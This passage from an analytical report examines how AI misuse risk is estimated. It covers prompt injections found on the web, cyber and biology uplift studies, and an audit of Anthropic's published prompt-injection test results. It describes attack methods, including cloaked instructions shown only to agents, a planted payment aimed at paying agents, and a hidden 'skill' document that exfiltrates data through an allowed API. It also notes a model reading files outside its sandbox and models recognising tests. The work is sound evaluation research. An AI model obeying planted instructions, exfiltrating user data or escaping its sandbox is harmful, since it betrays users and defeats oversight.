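To estimate the success rate, the researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these injections, with each page presented in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The closed-source models followed the injected instruction in 0.6 percent of runs and the small open ones in 4.2 percent. Stripping the pages to plain text raised the average across all models to 3.9 percent, probably because it removed the signs that the instruction had been hidden. Raw web responses gave the lowest rate, 0.2 percent,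 but about a quarter of those runs failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model, so the low rate is weak evidence that the models resisted the injections.

The 0.6 percent rate comes from five successes in 800 runs, and it applies to the instructions already on the web, which are mostly crude. An adaptive attacker would probably do better. The runs also tested only summaries, so they don't show whether an agent that followed an instruction would go on to place an order.

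The count of injections is a lower bound. It misses instructions in images, in other languages, in unfamiliar wordings or on pages behind a login. It also misses cloaked instructions, which a site shows only to AI agents while everyone else sees a clean page. Competent attackers have good reason to use cloaking, so the count could be least complete for the attacks that matter most.

Google scanned several editions of the same archive, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. It searched for known phrases, had Gemini classify the matches and checked the results by hand. Most were pranks, attempts to influence search results, advice to AI systems or attempts to keep them away. Google found few attempts at data theft and no significant number that used the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

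In Google's scan, malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, the tenfold rise in the retailer's example would take about two years, though a difference over three months is weak evidence of a trend. Google didn't publish the counts, so the rise could have been from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The scan also left out most social media and any wording that Google didn't already know.

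A search by the security firm Forcepoint found some more worrying cases. One page contained a complete PayPal transaction with instructions for agents that can make payments, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint found no sophisticated coordinated campaign, but the same templates appeared on several sites, which suggests that attackers share tools. None of these studies measured how many agents read the pages or how much money anybody lost.

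### What hacking benchmarks leave out

Similarly, tests of hacking ability don't measure the damage that hackers do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate its frequency and consequences. A benchmark identifies the hazard and provides part of the frequency estimate by showing whether the model can do the task. Whether criminals will use the model also depends on whether it saves them money, lets them attack more targets at once, needs little skill and gets past existing defences.

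Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing as their main example. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, although ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and language models write good phishing emails cheaply. Another monitoring group recorded a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishers. Scammers may not want better emails, since an obviously dubious message attracts only the most gullible people. A benchmark that scores how convincing an email is may therefore measure the wrong skill.

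Lukošiūtė and Swanda draw a similar lesson from research on fooling image classifiers. Thousands of papers have been published on the problem, but the two researchers found no documented case of a criminal using gradient-based attacks to cause harm.

These examples show that a capability can exist for years without causing much measured harm, but the harm could still increase. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that criminals may have been slow to adopt the models, and the phishing figures cover barely a year of ChatGPT. The models they tested, which answered most hacking questions but with only moderate accuracy, are also long out of date.

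### Asking experts to fill the gap

Experts can estimate a link in the chain that nobody can measure. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues tried this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (March 2025) for the step of a cyberattack on a large company in which a criminal group creates and installs malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25 percent.

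The researchers picked five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises. The fastest human team had taken 7 minutes on the easiest of these and five and a half hours on the hardest. For each task, the researchers asked security experts how likely the group would be to succeed if that were the hardest task its AI could solve. The experts had 15 minutes per task to give an estimate, discuss it in one of two panels and give a final estimate.

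The estimates were 30 to 35 percent for the models of the time and 40 to 65 percent for a model that could solve all of Cybench. Seven experts completed the exercise, but the researchers dropped two who had misunderstood the question. On the hardest task, the three remaining experts in one group gave 70, 70 and 75 percent, while the two in the other group both gave 38 percent. The average of these five answers is 58 percent, which is about 12 points from any expert's estimate at the closest.

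The groups disagreed about what the benchmark meant. One reasoned that many gangs lack technical skill, so an AI that can solve hard problems would help them a great deal. The other thought the exercises were too self-contained, because real malware has to handle many connected problems at once. Each expert heard only their own group's discussion, so the five estimates may be closer to two independent opinions. Murray and colleagues use the term "inference gap" for the difference between a test result and what experts think it means in the real world. They take the disagreement as a sign of how much this gap matters, and conclude that more exercises of the same kind wouldn't narrow it.

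In December 2025 a larger study extended the method to whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a state. Each multiplies four factors:

expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

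The probability of success is itself a product, because an attack in the model fails if any of its steps fails:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(last step, given the one before)

If an attack has six steps that each succeed 80 percent of the time, the whole attack works 26 percent of the time. If AI raises each step to 90 percent, that figure roughly doubles to 53 percent. Modest errors in the estimates for each step compound in the same way, producing a large error in the estimate for the whole attack.

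The researchers linked the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which quantities affect the likely values of others. In this network, benchmark scores affect every factor. A computer draws a value for each factor from one expert's range and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times across all the experts produces a range of possible losses.

Nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert reviewed its answers.

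The AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools might slow these attackers down. But part of the apparent drop is a side effect of the method, because the experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages.

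On the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, their probability estimates were within 6 percent of each other on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. When multiplied together, these differences made the human estimates of AI's effect more than ten times the simulated ones in some cases. Quantities produce larger differences because they have no upper limit. AI can at most quadruple a probability that starts at 25 percent, but it could attract any number of new attackers.

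The models also assume that attackers have full use of the AI's abilities. Murray and colleagues note that a further factor could represent the chance of getting past the AI's safeguards, but they left it out because determined attackers can still jailbreak leading AI models. A jailbreak test could be used to estimate that chance. For a persistent attacker, the right figure is the success rate after many attempts.

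### Whether expert judgement repairs the gap or hides it

Expert judgement can supply some of what a benchmark score leaves out. The score doesn't include the number of attackers or the cost of an attack. Building a risk model requires someone to write down estimates of both, so others can dispute a particular number. In the pilot, the disagreement was specifically about whether results from a tidy exercise are evidence of what would happen in a messy attack.

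The same method hides the split between the two camps of experts if a report gives only the final figure of 58 percent. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the humans, which could reflect the similarity of five personas played by one AI model more than real knowledge. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Comparisons within the risk model, such as which step of an attack AI helps most, may be more reliable, but they depend on the same estimates.

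Experts' estimates are most useful when somebody can later check them. Biology has provided a better check than Cybench. Cybench offered a chance to check estimates because the best models now solve nearly all of it, but attackers don't publish how often their malware fails.

### A trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use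 the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of 76 without it (6.6 percent).

Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. The prediction for the AI group was far too high, since even the upper end of a 95 percent interval for the true rate is about 13 percent. But the trial had too few successes to refute their view that AI would roughly double the success rate. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of three quarters to a 2.6-fold rise. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36 percent of the time.

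Other results suggest that the models helped a little. 69 percent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, a gap just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the results, they added an analysis that pooled all the tasks and put the average effect at 1.4-fold, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.6.

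AI helped novices much more on computer tasks than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on written and coding tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Laboratory work also required manual skills, and both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Models also often gave wrong DNA sequences, which a beginner may not notice.

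The trial is good evidence that benchmark scores overstated how much the models of mid-2025 helped untrained people in a laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about current models, which are more than a year newer, or about people with some training. Participants had four hours of instruction in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst case.

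Estimating harm would take several more steps, even with a reliable figure for the help novices get. In a companion study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold effect, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Their forecasts moved closer together after they saw the completed trial's results and one another's answers, but this doesn't necessarily make the forecasts more accurate.

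### Mythos and the flaws attackers use

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure their software. Anthropic said the model was much better at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached a different conclusion about each skill.

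For exploits, the research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. This is strong evidence of a jump in ability, but benchmarks can be easier than real attacks. For example, one of these benchmarks gives the model a description of the flaw and switches off the standard protections.

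The evidence on finding flaws came from real software. In May, 21 organisations together recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline. But they were also searching much harder, because Project Glasswing had provided up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. As with attack attempts, a higher total doesn't show that each search worked better. In curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

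AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The journalist Tom Quinn reports that AISI could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so these results are better read as a minimum for what current models can do.

If AI were already making attacks much more common, one might expect attackers to be exploiting many more security flaws. The security firm VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws with evidence of real attacks. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 additions to the list in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 percent of the flaws recorded in that period, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier.

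The percentage is a ratio of two counts, not the share of new flaws that attackers went on to exploit, because some of the 495 flaws are older. It also falls whenever researchers record more flaws, even if attackers exploit just as many, so the absolute number is more informative. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. The latest number will probably grow as more evidence arrives.

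VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3 percent. This count depends on how the flaw was discovered, so it would exclude a case in which a criminal used AI to exploit a flaw that a person had found.

The steady count is good evidence that the sharp rise in newly recorded flaws had not yet caused a matching rise in newly exploited ones. It is weak evidence about what Mythos-class models could do for criminals, because Anthropic didn't share one until April, and at first only with selected organisations. The count also doesn't measure damage, since a single flaw can let attackers into one company or thousands.

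### Measuring the missing terms

The retailer can measure some of the steps in its own chain. Staff could take a random sample of 200,000 page visits from the agent's logs and check the pages for planted instructions. They should use copies saved during the agent's visits, because a cloaked site may show staff a different page. If they find two malicious pages, the estimate is one in 100,000, with a 95 percent interval from about one in 830,000 to one in 28,000. That range is thirtyfold, but it is for the pages this agent reads rather than the web as a whole.

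The retailer can also reduce the later terms without knowing the earlier ones. Forcepoint notes that the damage from an injection grows with what the agent is allowed to do. If the retailer requires the customer's approval for any order above $50, and the agent can't give that approval itself, each uncancelled hijack costs at most $50 instead of $500. The expected loss in the worse year then falls from about $182,500 to at most $18,250, even if the agent is no harder to hijack.

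## Auditing a published result: a worked example

The retailer's loss estimate assumed that planted instructions hijack its shopping agent 0.2 percent of the time. The retailer might look for a better figure in a developer's system card. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 happens to give the same figure, 0.2 percent, for a single attempt on a prompt-injection benchmark. The same chapter also gives 0.56, 3.70 and 0 percent for the same model, so the retailer has to find out what each figure measures before using any of them.

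### Where the benchmark's attacks came from

The 0.2 percent comes from a fixed attack set, Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. Anthropic introduced it in June 2026, in its card for Claude Sonnet 5, to replace Gray Swan's older Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Claude models had scored at or near the best possible on the old benchmark for several releases, so it could barely distinguish a new model from the last one.

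Gray Swan built the replacement with AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers. It adds 28 new scenarios to the contest that Dziemian and colleagues described. In each scenario, people tried to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money. The builders removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that transferred well between the models in the contest.

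The selected attacks are stronger than typical ones, but they include none that exploit a weakness unique to Opus 5, because the contestants never attacked that model. Contestants did attack Gemini 3.1 Pro directly, so some attacks fit it unusually well, and Anthropic marks Gemini's result as not directly comparable.

The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the rival models ran through their public interfaces, which may include some. Any such safeguards should have helped the rivals, so they can't explain why Opus 5 did better. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0 percent of cases against Opus 5, 16.5 percent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

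Small differences on this benchmark mean little. If all 28 scenarios count equally, a single scenario in which 15 attempts succeed 56 percent of the time would produce the whole 2.0 percent. Opus 5's lead over Sol is probably too large to depend on one scenario, but its lead over Claude Mythos 5, at 2.6 percent, could easily depend on one.

### Why 13 coding scenarios fell and not 27

For coding, Anthropic used Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attacker, which made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. With extended thinking and no added safeguards, 0.56 percent of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Shade would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios (67 percent), but it broke 13.

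Shade made 8,000 attempts, so 0.56 percent is 45 successes. All of them came from 13 scenarios, where the average success rate was 1.7 percent, about three times the published figure. The other 27 scenarios aren't necessarily safe, since a scenario with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt would have a 13 percent chance of producing no successes in 200 attempts.

A beta-binomial curve that fits both published figures implies a correlation of about 0.026 between attempts on the same scenario. After the usual correction for this correlation, the 8,000 attempts provide about as much information as 1,300 independent ones. The curve also predicts about 2 broken scenarios after 10 attempts per scenario and 20 after 1,000, though two figures are weak support for extrapolation.

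The July table also has a row for Opus 5 "without thinking", with 0.41 percent of attempts and 8 of 40 scenarios. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that Gray Swan had found an error in these runs. A default setting had changed, so thinking had been on for the Claude 5 models. If the two rows otherwise used similar settings, the gap between 13 and 8 scenarios gives a rough idea of how much the result varies between runs.

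In the table, Shade broke Mythos 5 in 11 scenarios with Anthropic's probes on, up from 8 with them off. The probes check what a tool returns before the model acts on it, so they should make attacks harder, and this increase also looks like chance.

### Zero in 129 browser scenarios

The browser test ran in Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's agent products, with ten attempts on each of 129 scenarios. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded when Anthropic switched on auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Headlines about the result included The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

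Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of 2.3 percent on the share of scenarios where an attack would succeed. The 1,290 attempts aren't independent, so they don't support the lower figure of 0.23 percent. The 2.3 percent bound applies only to scenarios and attackers like those in the test, with ten attempts per scenario. Anthropic curated the scenarios rather than sampling them from real browsing.

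Most of the protection came from auto mode, not from Opus 5. Auto mode lowered the number of scenarios in which attackers succeeded from 11 to 0 for Opus 5, from 81 to 1 for the older Opus 4.8, and from 71 to 0 for Mythos 5. With auto mode on, Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by a single scenario.

It's also unclear how hard anyone tried to get past auto mode. In July, Anthropic called the browser test adaptive. In September, it described a version with 110 scenarios without calling it adaptive, and said it had taken the attacks from tests of Claude Opus 4.7 and applied them to newer models. If the July attacks had the same origin, the zero shows only that attacks written for an older model failed against safeguards they weren't designed to beat. Nasr and colleagues tested defences with similar earlier results and broke most of them.

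Attackers can also use a route that the browser test doesn't cover. VentureBeat describes an attack on Cowork by the security firm PromptArmor, in which a user connects a folder that contains confidential files and a planted document. The document looks like a harmless "skill" for the agent, but a hidden instruction makes the agent send private data through Anthropic's API, which the sandbox allows. The attack worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat gives no result for Opus 5.

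The retailer can't use the zero, because it runs its own agent rather than Claude Cowork and would presumably have to supply its own safeguards. The closest figure is the 3.70 percent of browser attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards. Using that instead of 0.2 percent raises the retailer's expected loss this year from about $730 to about $13,500. The new estimate is probably too high for the mostly crude instructions on the web today, because professional red-teamers wrote the test attacks and Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent always sees them.

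### The ranking depends on the setting

The table shows July's results for four Claude models with thinking on and no added safeguards. The benchmark column gives the success rate within 15 attempts. The other columns give the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Benchmark | Coding | Graphical interface | Browsing |
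|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |

Sonnet 5 has the lowest attack success rate in coding and browsing but the highest on the external Gray Swan benchmark. Mythos 5 did about as well as Opus 5 in coding, but about as badly as Opus 4.8 in browsing. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it reported that the model had the lowest attack success rate yet on the Gray Swan benchmark. That result was a poor predictor of how the model would handle web pages when run without safeguards.

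The figures in different columns aren't comparable, because the attackers, scenarios and numbers of attempts differ. The graphical test also covers very few scenarios. Opus 5's 0.54 percent is 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, and all 15 came from one scenario. The 95 percent interval for the share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed runs from 0.2 to 34 percent. Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 is its most robust Opus model is consistent with every column, but a claim that it is the most robust Claude model would not be.

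### Generous access for a weak attacker

Anthropic calls its threat model for the adaptive tests deliberately permissive. The attacker trains on the test scenarios and gets many attempts, while a real attacker doesn't know the victim's set-up and risks detection with each try. Both differences suggest that the published rates are too high.

The argument has limits. Anthropic itself points out that one planted page can reach every agent that reads it, so an attacker may get many attempts without much extra work. An attacker can also buy the same product and practice on it before attacking a victim.

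The coding test also has a bias in the opposite direction. Gray Swan tuned Shade on earlier models and used it unchanged on Opus 5, and attacks are often much less effective against a new model. The July card also didn't include results from people attacking Opus 5 directly, because Anthropic was still setting up its bug bounty.

Anthropic's September card gives some idea of how much this mattered. It reports new tests on the same 40 coding scenarios, with thinking on:

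| Test | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| July, old attacker | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.31% (7 of 40) |
| September, old attacker, fallback on | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.3% (7 of 40) |
| September, stronger attacker, fallback on | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) |
| The same, with probes | 18.21% (40 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |

"Fallback" means that an older model may answer when a safety classifier blocks a request, for example because it looks like hacking. With the old attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 57 percent of the valid responses in Opus 5's test and none in Sonnet 5's. Opus 5's rate rose nearly fivefold, while Sonnet 5's stayed the same. At least in this test, a safeguard against hacking therefore made the product easier to hijack by handing requests to a weaker model.

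Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The attacker's effect is clearest for Sonnet 5, whose rate rose about 65-fold, because its earlier result didn't involve fallback. Opus 5's 90.93 percent includes attacks on both Opus 5 and the fallback model. Anthropic reports that some attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself, but doesn't say how many. The probes stopped most attempts, but at least one attack still succeeded in each of Opus 5's 40 scenarios.

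The attacker in July's test therefore had generous access but was too weak to exploit it. The 90.93 percent isn't a forecast for real attacks either, since the stronger attacker also trained on the test scenarios. Anthropic treats this evaluation as a stress test but plans to make it the company's main coding benchmark.

### What changed by the autumn

By September, the Gray Swan benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Anthropic had stopped reporting results for models that contestants had targeted. Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0 to 4.8 percent. Both the attacks and the system under test had changed, so the increase doesn't mean the model got worse. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0 percent, and the best rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2 percent.

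Claude Opus 5.5 followed later that month. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The system card reports that Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text in user messages among the areas where the model behaves differently, which may be related. The July chapter defines prompt injection as an instruction hidden in a tool's output, so its tests would miss a malicious email that a user pastes into the chat.

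An auditor should also ask whether the model recognised the tests. In Anthropic's behavioural audits, awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 32 percent of Opus 5's transcripts, according to cheema, compared with 43 percent for Mythos 5.2 in November. The July chapter gives no such figure for the prompt-injection tests, which are separate from those audits.

### What OpenAI and Google disclose

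The retailer might want to compare Opus 5 with models from OpenAI and Google, but VentureBeat found in mid-2026 that OpenAI published a single score and Google published none. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, but that doesn't help a buyer choose between two models.

Google has since disclosed more in a report by Kurakin and colleagues, which gives success rates for three Gemini models. The tests excluded Google's other protections and covered only harmless actions, so the 13 percent for Gemini 4 Argon can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figures.

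Gray Swan's benchmark is the closest thing to a common test, although it uses fixed attacks and the safeguards differ between models. An auditor can find many problems in Anthropic's chapter because Anthropic publishes rates for attempts and scenarios, with and without safeguards. A single score would give an auditor almost nothing to check, so the retailer shouldn't count the number of problems against Anthropic.

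### A reporting template

Kaur did a preliminary review of nine documents in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta described their models. Only one result included the exact numbers of both failures and trials for a yes-or-no harm rate, and none included the correlation between trials. The documents date from 2023 to May 2025, so the review doesn't show what developers report now.

Kaur also proposes a 22-field template for developers to fill in for each model and each kind of harm before using a clean result as evidence of safety. Most of the fields are just as useful when a test finds failures. The table below is a shortened version, filled in for Opus 5's July coding test. The last row, which is not in Kaur's template, would have made September's changes easier to follow.

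| What to report | Opus 5, coding, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Harm and attacker | Prompt injection by Shade, tuned on earlier models |
| Unit of a trial | Attempts and scenarios, both given |
| Failures and trials | 13 of 40 scenarios; 45 of 8,000 attempts, worked out from the percentage |
| Correlation between attempts on a scenario | Not given; about 0.026 from a fitted curve |
| 95 percent interval | Not given; 19 to 49 percent of scenarios |
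| Smallest difference the test was designed to detect | Not given |
| Attacker's success on a system known to be weak | No formal control; 38 of 40 scenarios on Opus 4.8 without thinking |
| Attacker's success on an acceptable system | Not given |
| Success with types of attack kept out of training | Not given |
| Claim the result supports | This attacker breaks Opus 5 less often than Opus 4.8 on these scenarios |
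| Safeguards and fallback models | Without added safeguards and with probes; effect of fallback not given |

Using Opus 4.8 as the control may make the result look better than it is, because Gray Swan may have tuned Shade on that model. Anthropic could fill most of the gaps from logs that it or Gray Swan already holds. The success rate on an acceptable system is harder to supply, because someone first has to decide what counts as acceptable.

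### What outside evaluators can check

Outsiders have already found problems that Anthropic missed. Gray Swan identified the mislabelled thinking runs, though the runs were Gray Swan's own. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its internal tests, caught several recent incidents, including one in which a Fable 5.1 model read files outside its sandbox.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

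An evaluator with access like METR's could answer questions that the Opus 5 card leaves open, such as how many successes each scenario had, whether anyone left out runs, and how many of the stronger attacker's successes were against Opus 5 itself. Evaluators can also estimate things that customers cannot measure. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a METR estimate that AI makes Anthropic's own AI research about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps up to 3 times.

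An evaluator can't learn from a company's records how a skilled attacker would approach a particular customer's agent, so somebody still has to test that. The records also don't make two companies' figures comparable. To compare them, METR, the only evaluator named in both announcements, would have to run the same attacker against both companies' models with equivalent safeguards. The scope agreed with OpenAI may not cover that.

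Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish than METR. Since September, Anthropic has also required external tests to run with its blocking classifiers on. The results of these tests should be closer to what customers experience, but an evaluator who wants to know how robust Opus 5 is by itself now needs a record of which model answered each request.
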